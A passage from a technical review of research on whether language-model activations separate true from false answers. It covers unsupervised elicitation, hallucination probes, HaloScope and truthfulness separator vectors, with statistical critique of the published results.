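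Schouten and Bloem offer a way to detect some of the failures without labels. Their method ranks directions by how strongly the two texts in each pair move in opposite ways. On Amazon reviews, one direction scored far higher than the rest, and the methods were accurate. On datasets where several directions scored similarly, CCS was less reliable and its accuracy varied with its random starting point. A researcher could therefore treat a second direction with a similar score as a warning. A single dominant direction gives only limited reassurance, because Alice's opinion could also produce one.

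*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* repeated the test with distractors in 2026, using a wider range of methods. Every method was less accurate when the data contained a highly salient feature other than truth. Agreement with a user's opinion reduced accuracy more than punctuation or grammatical tense did, presumably because it is more salient to the model. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation, but not on the full set of tests.

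They also tested whether a prompt could direct the methods to a less salient feature by asking for labels of sexual explicitness on a collection of online comments. For all but one of the methods, the labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. This included methods trained on labelled easy examples, so a few labels don't necessarily prevent a method from finding a more prominent feature instead.

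## Do a model's own correct and mistaken answers separate?

Most of the evidence so far comes from statements that researchers wrote. When a model answers questions itself, its mistakes have different causes, which may affect its activations differently. For example, a model may guess a city when asked where an obscure person was born, but it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and Chicago often appear together in its training text.

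Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared these two kinds of mistake with correct answers. Guesses formed a fairly distinct group, but mistakes like the one about Obama were mixed in with the correct answers.

### Sorting mistakes by what the model relied on

The Obama example is only an illustration. The actual prompts were unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 prompts, and the researchers checked the answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts.

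They then sorted the mistakes by how much each answer depended on the person's name. Earlier research had found that models recall a fact in three steps. Early layers gather what the model knows about the person at the position of the name, attention in the middle layers carries this to the end of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues interrupted the second step by blocking attention to the name, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If P and Q are the probabilities of the next token before and after blocking, and M is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

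JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between the model's normal prediction and its prediction when it cannot use the person's name is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% normally and 10% when it cannot use Obama's name. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is about 0.4. For a guess about an unknown person, the probability might fall only from 6% to 4%, so the divergence is close to 0.

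The cutoff was the average divergence for correct answers. Mistakes above it are called "associated hallucinations", because a strong but misleading association with the person produced them, and mistakes below it are called "unassociated hallucinations".

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated mistakes | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated mistakes | 7,381 | 7,655 |

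About one mistake in six was associated, but the proportion was higher for the most famous people than for the least famous. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated mistakes and 1% were associated. For those with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%.

### Which mistakes form a group

Cheang and colleagues examined the activation vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In LLaMA's early layers, the average cosine similarity between vectors in the same category was about 0.9. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated mistakes, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated mistakes. The researchers explain that in unassociated mistakes, little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, so the vectors mostly reflect the wording that many prompts share. The vectors for correct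 answers are more spread out because each contains information about a different person.

They measured the separation with the silhouette coefficient and the Davies–Bouldin index. For two groups, the index is

DB = (r₁ + r₂) / d

where r₁ and r₂ are the average distances of each group's members from its centre, and d is the distance between the centres. Lower values mean better separation. The last column of the table is our estimate of how much of the total variation the difference between the groups accounts for. It equals 1/(1 + DB²) if the groups are equally large and equally spread out, which is only roughly true here.

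| Model | Mistakes compared with correct answers | Silhouette | DB | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated | 0.397 | 0.93 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Unassociated | 0.327 | 1.13 | 44% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Associated | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Associated | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.2% |

Silhouettes of 0.33 to 0.40 are high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports silhouettes between 0.12 and 0.32 for k-means clusters of model features from mathematics problems, even though k-means looks for compact groups. The difference between correct answers and unassociated mistakes is therefore so prominent that a search for two groups in this data would probably find something close to it. The difference between correct answers and associated mistakes accounts for so little of the variation that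 the same search would almost certainly miss it.

Detectors trained with labels showed the same contrast. The table gives their AUROC on LLaMA-3-8B for distinguishing each kind of mistake from correct answers.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated mistakes | Associated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
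| Activation vectors at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| The person's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Neither a high silhouette score nor an AUROC of 0.93 establishes a gap between correct and mistaken answers. If the detector's scores for the two groups formed equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean their averages were about 2.1 standard deviations apart, barely enough for a dip between the peaks in the combined scores.

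Cheang and colleagues found further evidence of a clear separation, in their view, when they varied the detector's threshold. The detector gives each answer a probability of being mistaken, and only about 10% of the answers had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. However, an overconfident detector produces extreme probabilities even when there is no gap between correct and mistaken answers. The detector for associated mistakes had an AUROC of 0.69, so nearly all of its probabilities would fall between 0.1 and 0.9 if they were well calibrated, but only about 23% did. The shortage of intermediate probabilities may therefore come from the detector rather than the activations.

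A fine-tuning experiment showed that associated mistakes closely resemble correct answers. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated mistakes and to keep answering prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated mistakes, 28% of those that had led to associated mistakes, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse prompts that had led to associated mistakes, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

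### Does the separation mark recall or truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. If they are right, a researcher who found clusters of recalled and guessed answers without using labels could easily mistake them for true and false answers. Suppose the researcher's method split LLaMA's answers perfectly into recalled and guessed, with every correct answer among the recalled ones. Labeling the recalled answers correct and the guesses mistaken would be right 89% of the time. But 29% of the answers labeled correct would be wrong, and the researcher could not tell from the clusters which ones they were.

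The labelling rule produces part of this result. It defines unassociated mistakes as those that depend on the name less than the average correct answer does, so it isn't surprising that their activations differ from those of correct answers. The rule also leaves the mistakes that most resemble correct answers out of that comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the rule explains the differences in attention, but they also found that corrupting the vectors at the name and at the last token affected correct answers and associated mistakes in similar ways. This evidence is only partly independent of the rule, because corrupting the vectors at the name will probably change any answer that depends heavily on the name.

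The overlap between correct answers and associated mistakes is harder to attribute to the rule. Both depend strongly on the name, but they could still have differed along another direction related to truth. If truth were a prominent feature at this point, more than a thousand mistakes per model should have been enough to reveal it. The labelled detector's AUROC of 0.69 suggests a weak signal. This signal doesn't come from fame or the probability of the answer, since the detectors based on those were at chance.

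Some correct answers must also depend on the name less than average, because the cutoff is the average for correct answers. The correct answers that depend on it least should lie among the guesses if the groups reflect recall, and with the other correct answers if they reflect truth. Comparing correct and mistaken answers with the same divergence would test this. Another option is to sort mistakes without using the model's internals, which would avoid the circularity. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, distinguishes mistakes that go away when someone rephrases the question from those that persist.

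Fame could also explain the separation. Page views alone distinguished unassociated mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The type of question may contribute too, because prompts about birth dates and mothers' names are worded differently and the model may know more birth dates. But question type can't fully explain such signals. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, paired each correct answer with a mistake on the same type of question. Their linear probe, using individual units of the per-position networks at the end of the prompt, still predicted Mistral's mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.83.

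Both studies used vectors recorded before the model wrote its answer. These vectors can contain information about the coming answer and how much the model can recall, but the model has not yet processed a finished statement that could be true or false. Marks and Tegmark took their vectors after the end of a statement, so the finding about recall doesn't contradict theirs.

The result comes from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four questions about people, so it is also unclear how far it extends. Associated mistakes may matter more in stronger models, which have fewer gaps in their knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude on questions that required choosing between two candidates. In 61% of its mistakes, the model could correctly answer separate questions about both of the facts needed to decide. It got both wrong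 in at most 5.5%. These mistakes aren't necessarily associated ones in the sense used above, and the figures don't measure activations. But if few mistakes come from ignorance, a cluster of guesses would include few of them.

### Questions that a model answers correctly half the time

If a model gives both correct and mistaken answers to the same question, the subject is equally famous in both cases, so its fame can't be used to separate them. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built a dataset of such answers. They asked two older models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, each question from part of TriviaQA ten times and kept, for each model, the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini, another language model, judged the answers.

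Servedio and colleagues also made a harder version of Azaria and Mitchell's simple true-or-false statements. The original false statements contain random substitutions, and some are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In the harder version, they kept only facts to which the model assigned a relatively high probability, and chose false alternatives with about the same probability as the truth or higher. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network on all but one topic or quiz website at a time, and tested it on the one left out.

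| Test data | Llama 2-7b, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 83% | 71% |
| Statements with plausible falsehoods | 74–77% | 64–65% |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | 59% | 58% |

The drop in accuracy from the first row to the second suggests that implausible wording had made the original task easier. But most of the accuracy remained even when the false statements were as probable as the true ones. This is further evidence that activations contain information about truth beyond how probable a statement is.

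Accuracy on the models' own answers was much lower, at 59%. If the scores formed two equal bell curves, that accuracy would put their averages only half a standard deviation apart. Unlike the study of recall, this one used vectors from the end of a completed text, so the position of the vectors doesn't explain the weak result. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the detectable difference between a model's correct and mistaken answers comes from differences between the questions, and that little remains when both kinds of answer come from the same questions.

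The test may be too hard to show what the activations contain when the model has learned the answer. Servedio and colleagues interpret a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has learned the right answer but sometimes fails to use it. The mixture could equally mean that the model has learned only that the answer is one of two candidates, and outputs one at random. Its activations would then contain no information about which is true for a probe to find.

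Results vary widely in other work on models' own answers. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 for probes on medical models. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested probes on 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. AUROC averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, where a model has to stay faithful to the documents it is given, the same kinds of probe did no better than chance with Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these figures are below 0.92, so if the scores for correct and mistaken answers formed two equal bell curves, there would usually be no dip between them.

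### Answers that a benchmark supplies

Many studies described as detecting hallucinations give the model a question with a correct or incorrect answer from a benchmark, instead of having it produce its own answer, and read the activations after that answer. This is closer to the earlier experiments on prepared statements, and the results are usually much better than with the model's own answers.

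Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, used this approach with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, at least 0.997 on HaluEval, and at least 0.998 on simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets.

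Aiersilan describes the correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers as forming distinct clusters in t-SNE maps, and takes this to confirm that the separation is real. But t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, and an AUROC of 0.91 is just below the level at which two equal bell curves, added together, would show a dip in the middle. The probes' results may also be slightly too favourable, because each comes from the best layer and the test sets had only about 80 items.

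The same study calculates another internal measure, the EigenScore, whose distributions for correct and incorrect answers overlap almost completely. On TruthfulQA in Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.433. To calculate it, the researcher lets the model continue the same prompt ten times and measures how much the resulting vectors differ from one another:

EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI)

Each row of X is one continuation's vector minus the average vector, D is the number of dimensions, and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. The score is high when the continuations diverge, which suggests that the model is uncertain.

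One internal measure separates the answers almost perfectly, but the EigenScore fails to because it depends only on the question, not on the supplied answer. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Both versions get the same score, apart from random variation between samples, so the distributions have to overlap. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch between the score and the supplied answers. The overlap is therefore not evidence against clusters of true and false answers, and it doesn't show that the EigenScore would fail on answers the model had written itself.

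High scores on supplied answers can also come from the answers' wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a measure using only the answers' text had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. One of their probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. On TruthfulQA, the text measure reached 0.69, so wording explains less there.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that correct and incorrect supplied answers differed mainly by a shift along one direction, across three models and three datasets. The averages of the two groups were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along this direction, but it accounted for less than 3% of the total variation, unlike the separation between recalled and guessed answers, which dominated the variation. A probe using all dimensions reached an average AUROC of 0.952, but a method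 based on the most prominent division would probably miss the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

The shape of the scores also shows that the bell-curve estimates are rough. Lee and colleagues found that neither class's scores followed a bell curve in any of their nine combinations of model and dataset. In some combinations, the scores within a class were spread almost evenly.

They then tested whether the direction also works on answers that a model writes itself. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe for TruthfulQA's supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The same direction had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 answers that the model had written, slightly worse than guessing. A direction estimated from the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the first direction, with a cosine of −0.095. This was a small pilot on one model, and TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit misconceptions,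 but the result shows that a clear separation between prepared answers may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

### A search for clusters with k-means

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, looked for clusters in the activations of models responding to false claims with invented citations. They reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA and applied k-means. K-means uses no labels, but the researchers used labels in two other steps. For each hallucinated response, they kept only the five layers whose attention correlated most strongly with labels marking hallucinated tokens. They also chose the number of clusters so that the share of hallucinated responses in each cluster was as close as possible to 0% or 100%. They still found no obvious pattern, although two clusters had a slightly higher share of hallucinated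 responses than the rest.

The study pooled vectors from different layers, which probably hid any difference between true and false responses. Activations change so much from layer to layer that the points formed a curved horn, with the layers in order along it. K-means would tend to cut such a shape into groups of layers, much as it split the statements in dataset C by topic. Mao and colleagues also kept all 32 layers for responses without hallucinations, but only five for hallucinated responses. The slightly higher share in two clusters could therefore reflect which five layers they selected.

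The labels were also unreliable. GPT-4.1 decided which responses were hallucinated, and it was right only 75.2% of the time on a benchmark with known answers. With so many errors, even a cluster containing only false responses would have looked mixed, so finding no pattern is weak evidence against clusters. A fairer search would examine one layer at a time, using answers to ordinary questions and more reliable labels.

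## Does unlabelled data help a classifier of truth?

In the clearest published test, adding unlabelled answers to a few dozen labelled ones raised a classifier's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. However, the researchers had first used the labelled answers to change the model's activations, so the gain is weak evidence about whether true and false answers formed clusters beforehand. An earlier method, HaloScope, did not change the activations. It did well in its original tests but much worse in a later one.

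Both methods classify a model's own answers, which are cheap to collect and expensive to check.

### HaloScope treats false answers as outliers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe a collection of unlabelled answers as a mixture of two distributions:

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) P(true) + π P(false)

Here π is the unknown share of false answers. To guess which answers are false, the method takes the activation vector at the end of each answer and subtracts the average vector. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which these centred vectors vary most, which are the principal components. Each answer, with centred vector f, gets a membership score

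ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the top k directions and σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. The method guesses that answers scoring above a threshold T are false and the rest are true. It then trains a small neural network on these guesses, and the network classifies new answers.

The score squares the projections, so it measures how far an answer lies from the overall average but not on which side. Du and colleagues expect false answers to be a minority that lies farther out, which differs from the cluster assumption. Suppose true and false answers form two compact groups whose centres are 10 units apart. If a fifth of the answers are false, the overall average is 2 units from the true group and 8 from the false one, so false answers score about 16 times as high. If half are false, both groups are 5 units from the average and get the same scores. The method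 would therefore fail on dataset D, the clearest example of two clusters, but it could succeed on a single hump if the false answers were more spread out than the true ones.

With Llama-2-7b-chat, HaloScope's AUROC was 0.786 on TruthfulQA, 0.774 on TriviaQA, and, on two datasets of questions about a passage, 0.764 (CoQA) and 0.940 (TyDiQA-GP). A classifier trained with the correct label for every answer did only slightly better on TruthfulQA, at 0.810.

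Du and colleagues plot the membership scores only for TyDiQA-GP, the dataset with the highest AUROC. They describe the separation between true and false answers as reasonable but don't measure the overlap. Using the membership scores directly worked less well than the trained network on all four datasets. If the network's own scores formed two equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.940 would mean that scores were about as dense midway between the class averages as at either average. An AUROC of 0.786 would put the averages only 1.1 standard deviations apart, with no dip in density between them.

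HaloScope also needs some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers per dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. On TruthfulQA, they had 512 unlabelled answers, about five times as many. They do not report how well a classifier trained on those 100 labelled answers alone would do, so their results don't show how much the unlabelled answers add.

They did vary the number of unlabelled answers:

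| Unlabelled TruthfulQA answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.733 |
| 200 | 0.761 |
| 300 | 0.756 |
| 400 | 0.730 |
| 500 | 0.755 |
| 512 | 0.786 |

Du and colleagues conclude that performance falls slightly with less data. But the last 12 answers appear to help more than the 400 before them, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. With only about 204 test answers, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. A different random split of the data gave 0.764 instead of 0.786.

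### Later tests of HaloScope

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of false answers on 17 datasets. Some of the team also worked on HaloScope. The table shows the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, and requires neither labels nor activations.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
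|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network, trained with labels | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Li and colleagues gave HaloScope more help from labels than it had in the original study, because they chose its directions and threshold using the labels of the whole training set. But they took activations from the last layer by default, while Du and colleagues had found layers 8 to 14 best in Llama-2-7b-chat. That choice may explain part of the drop. The last layer does contain the information, since Azaria and Mitchell's network also used it and did much better, but correctness probably wasn't among the most prominent directions there.

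Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that HaloScope performed close to chance on five of six datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.67 on the sixth, HaluBench. This is weaker evidence against the method because the score they describe differs from the original. Theirs is the error left after reconstructing a vector from the top directions, so it measures what lies outside those directions, while the original measures what lies within them.

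Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide which answers are true. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if BLEURT, a program that scores the similarity of two texts, scored it above 0.5 against a reference answer. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) tested HaloScope with labels from BLEURT and again with labels from GPT-4o. For Qwen-2.5-7b on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.813 with BLEURT's labels and 0.634 with GPT-4o's. Perhaps the prominent directions partly capture an answer's length or style, which also affects its similarity to the reference. Li and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o mini, so the lower scores in their benchmark are less surprising.

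*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that test labels from a language model make detectors based on language models look better than they are.

### Reshaping the activations with a few labels

Park and colleagues start from the observation that true and false answers overlap heavily in the final layer. In their t-SNE map of TruthfulQA answers in LLaMA-3.1-8b, the two kinds are mixed together. They therefore train a Truthfulness Separator Vector, v, and add it to the model's activations at an earlier layer l, at every token:

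h⁽ˡ⁾ → h⁽ˡ⁾ + λv

The vector's strength λ is 5, and the best layers for adding it are between about the 4th and the 10th. The model has already written its answer when the vector is added, so the vector affects only the classification.

Adding the same vector to every answer can't separate true from false at layer l, because it moves all the points by the same amount. The separation comes from the later layers, which are non-linear, so the same shift has different effects depending on the original activations.

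Let r be the resulting vector at the last token of the final layer, scaled to length 1. Each class has a prototype, μ_true or μ_false, which is a direction around which its answers should gather. The probability that an answer is true is

p(true) = exp(κ μ_true · r) / [exp(κ μ_true · r) + exp(κ μ_false · r)]

where κ is 10. Training adjusts v to minimise the average of −log p(correct label) over the labelled answers, which pulls each answer towards its own class's prototype and away from the other. After every step, each prototype also moves slightly towards the current average of its class. Since there are only two classes, the formula equals σ(κ(μ_true − μ_false) · r), so the final classifier is a linear probe on the reshaped activations.

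The first phase of training uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. In the second phase, the method guesses labels for the unlabelled answers by optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Here it assigns M answers to two classes by minimising

−Σₘ Σ_c Qₘc log Pₘc − εH(Q)

where Pₘc is the current classifier's probability that answer m belongs to class c, divided by M. Qₘc is the assigned probability, also divided by M. The entropy term H(Q) makes the assignments less extreme. There are two constraints. Each answer's probabilities must add up to 1 (before the division by M), and the total share of answers assigned to each class must match the share among the labelled answers.

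With two classes, the solution has a simple form:

q(true) = σ( (1/ε) ln[p/(1 − p)] + b )

The constant b is the same for every answer and is set to give the required share of true answers. With ε at 0.05, almost all guessed probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If b is 0, an answer with p = 0.6 gets a guessed probability of 99.97%. The step therefore sets a threshold from the expected share of true answers rather than by finding a sparse region between two groups.

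The method then keeps the 128 answers with the most confident guesses, adds them to the labelled set and resumes training.

### How much the unlabelled answers add

Park and colleagues also tested their method after only the first phase, a comparison that is missing for HaloScope. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA-3.1-8b. In the last column, every answer in the unlabelled set has its correct label.

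| Dataset | Few labels alone | With unlabelled answers | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open (general knowledge) | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Adding the unlabelled answers closed between half and three quarters of the gap to full labelling. The gain was similar on all four datasets, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one small test set. The second phase also doubled the training time, which could account for some of the gain, but Park and colleagues tried a longer first phase and found no reason to use it.

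Most of the classifier's performance comes from the labelled examples, and the method uses more of them than the headline figure of 32. Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled answers per dataset to choose the layer, as HaloScope did, and tuned the other settings on the 100 from TruthfulQA. The full labelled set for TruthfulQA has only about 500 answers. The result therefore shows that 132 labels can do nearly as well as about 600, which is useful but a smaller saving than replacing a large labelled dataset.

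Unlabelled answers did not always help. On TriviaQA, when the method added only its most confident guesses (fewer than 64), AUROC fell from 0.808 with labels alone to 0.783. All of those guesses were correct, so wrong labels can't explain the drop. The most confident answers may have been too similar to represent the rest. With the largest selection, 87% of the guesses were correct and AUROC was 0.810, so nearly all of the gain over labels alone was lost.

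Wrong guesses also reduce the benefit. Park and colleagues reversed some of the guessed labels for TruthfulQA and found that AUROC fell from 0.842 with 5% wrong, as in the original run, to 0.826 with 15% wrong and 0.813 with 25% wrong, barely above the result for labelled data alone. This matters most for mistakes whose activations resemble those of correct answers, like the associated mistakes that Cheang and colleagues studied, because a classifier may confidently label them "true".

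The method also relies on the labelled and unlabelled answers having about the same share of true ones. When Park and colleagues chose labelled examples with the shares of true and false answers reversed, AUROC fell to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and 0.827 on SciQ. A researcher who labels only answers to easy questions would probably create this mismatch, because models answer more of those questions correctly.

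### Were the clusters there before training?

After training, true and false answers look like two groups in Park and colleagues' t-SNE map, but they may not have been two groups in the original activations. The training objective rewards any vector that gathers the labelled examples around two prototypes, and only the labels refer to truth. The same procedure would presumably produce a sport group and a non-sport group if the labels marked whether a question was about sport.

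The locations of the groups are also largely arbitrary. The prototypes start in random directions, and each update keeps 99% of the old prototype. With 32 labelled answers, which fit in one batch, the first phase makes about 20 updates, so the random start still makes up about 82% (0.99²⁰) of each prototype before rescaling. The vector therefore mostly moves the answers to the prototypes, rather than the prototypes moving to existing groups.

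In a control without the vector, the prototypes used the original final-layer activations and gave an AUROC of 0.522 on TruthfulQA from labels alone and 0.520 with unlabelled answers added. Park and colleagues conclude that unlabelled answers help only once the activations are well structured. But the prototypes start at random positions and move slowly, so they would do badly on almost any data without the vector to move the answers towards them. Azaria and Mitchell's network reached 0.782 with full labels on unmodified activations, so those activations contained much more information than the control's results suggest.

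A fairer test would train an ordinary linear probe on unmodified activations from a middle layer, once with 32 labels alone and once with the unlabelled answers added. No published study appears to have made this comparison for truth. Without it, the control's failure is weak evidence against clusters in the original activations, and the full method's success is not evidence for them.

Even in the reshaped activations, it is uncertain whether there is a gap between true and false statements. All the AUROCs that Park and colleagues report for their method are below 0.92, even with full labels. If the scores formed two equal bell curves, AUROCs this low would mean the curves overlapped too much to leave a dip between them. The bell-curve assumption may well be wrong here, because training pushes scores towards two extremes. But if the TruthfulQA answers do form two tight groups, an AUROC of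 0.842 means that about 16% of them are in the wrong group.

### Transfer to other questions

A vector trained on TruthfulQA and applied directly to TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA. It did almost as well as training on 64 TriviaQA labels without unlabelled answers. This suggests that the vector brings out something common to both datasets, which fits Azizian and colleagues' finding that probes transfer among general-knowledge datasets. The result doesn't show that the vector would transfer to arithmetic or biology, where their probes failed.

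HaloScope's transfer test was easier because the method still trained its classifier on TruthfulQA answers. It used directions found in TriviaQA only to guess those answers' labels. This gave an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.786 when the directions came from TruthfulQA itself. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the unlabelled answers differ drastically from the test questions.

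The vector's advantage may also be smaller on other tasks. *TPA* (2025) tested the vector with Mistral-7B on RAGTruth's document-based tasks and reports an AUROC of 0.797. A method trained on labelled examples, which traces how different parts of the model contribute to each word's probability, reached 0.910.

### Other uses of unlabelled answers

Newer methods often use unlabelled data without requiring true and false answers to form clusters. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) uses unlabelled activations only to compress the data into a small set of patterns across layers and coordinates. It then uses labels to train a simple classifier on those patterns. This can reduce the number of labels needed if the compression keeps the information about truth, even when no gap separates true from false answers.

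Another approach takes the guessed labels from the model's own judgement. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) asks a model to check each statement, then trains a probe on the activations from that check, using the model's uncertainty as a soft label. The method had the best accuracy on 15 of 18 sets of statements. This may be partly because it uses activations from the check. A probe trained on those activations with correct labels also did better than Azaria and Mitchell's network, which uses activations from the statement alone.

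Self-training can also happen entirely in prompts. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes a method in which a model labels a set of examples, then labels them again with some of its earlier labels in the prompt. If the first labels follow a feature more salient than truth, repeating the process adds no outside information to correct them.

Some researchers train the language model itself on unlabelled questions and use a classifier only to filter the answers it trains on. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a linear probe trained on a small labelled set scores several candidate answers to each unlabelled instruction, and the model trains on the answers that pass. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a separate classifier of correct reasoning in a similar way, because a model's confidence in its own answers can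 be unreliable. In both cases, the unlabelled data may improve the model's answers without making the classifier better at recognising true ones.

In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid guessing labels by asking a model to write both truthful and false answers. They report a 6.55% improvement over a competitive earlier method. But false answers written on request may differ from a model's real mistakes, as benchmark answers did in Lee and colleagues' pilot.
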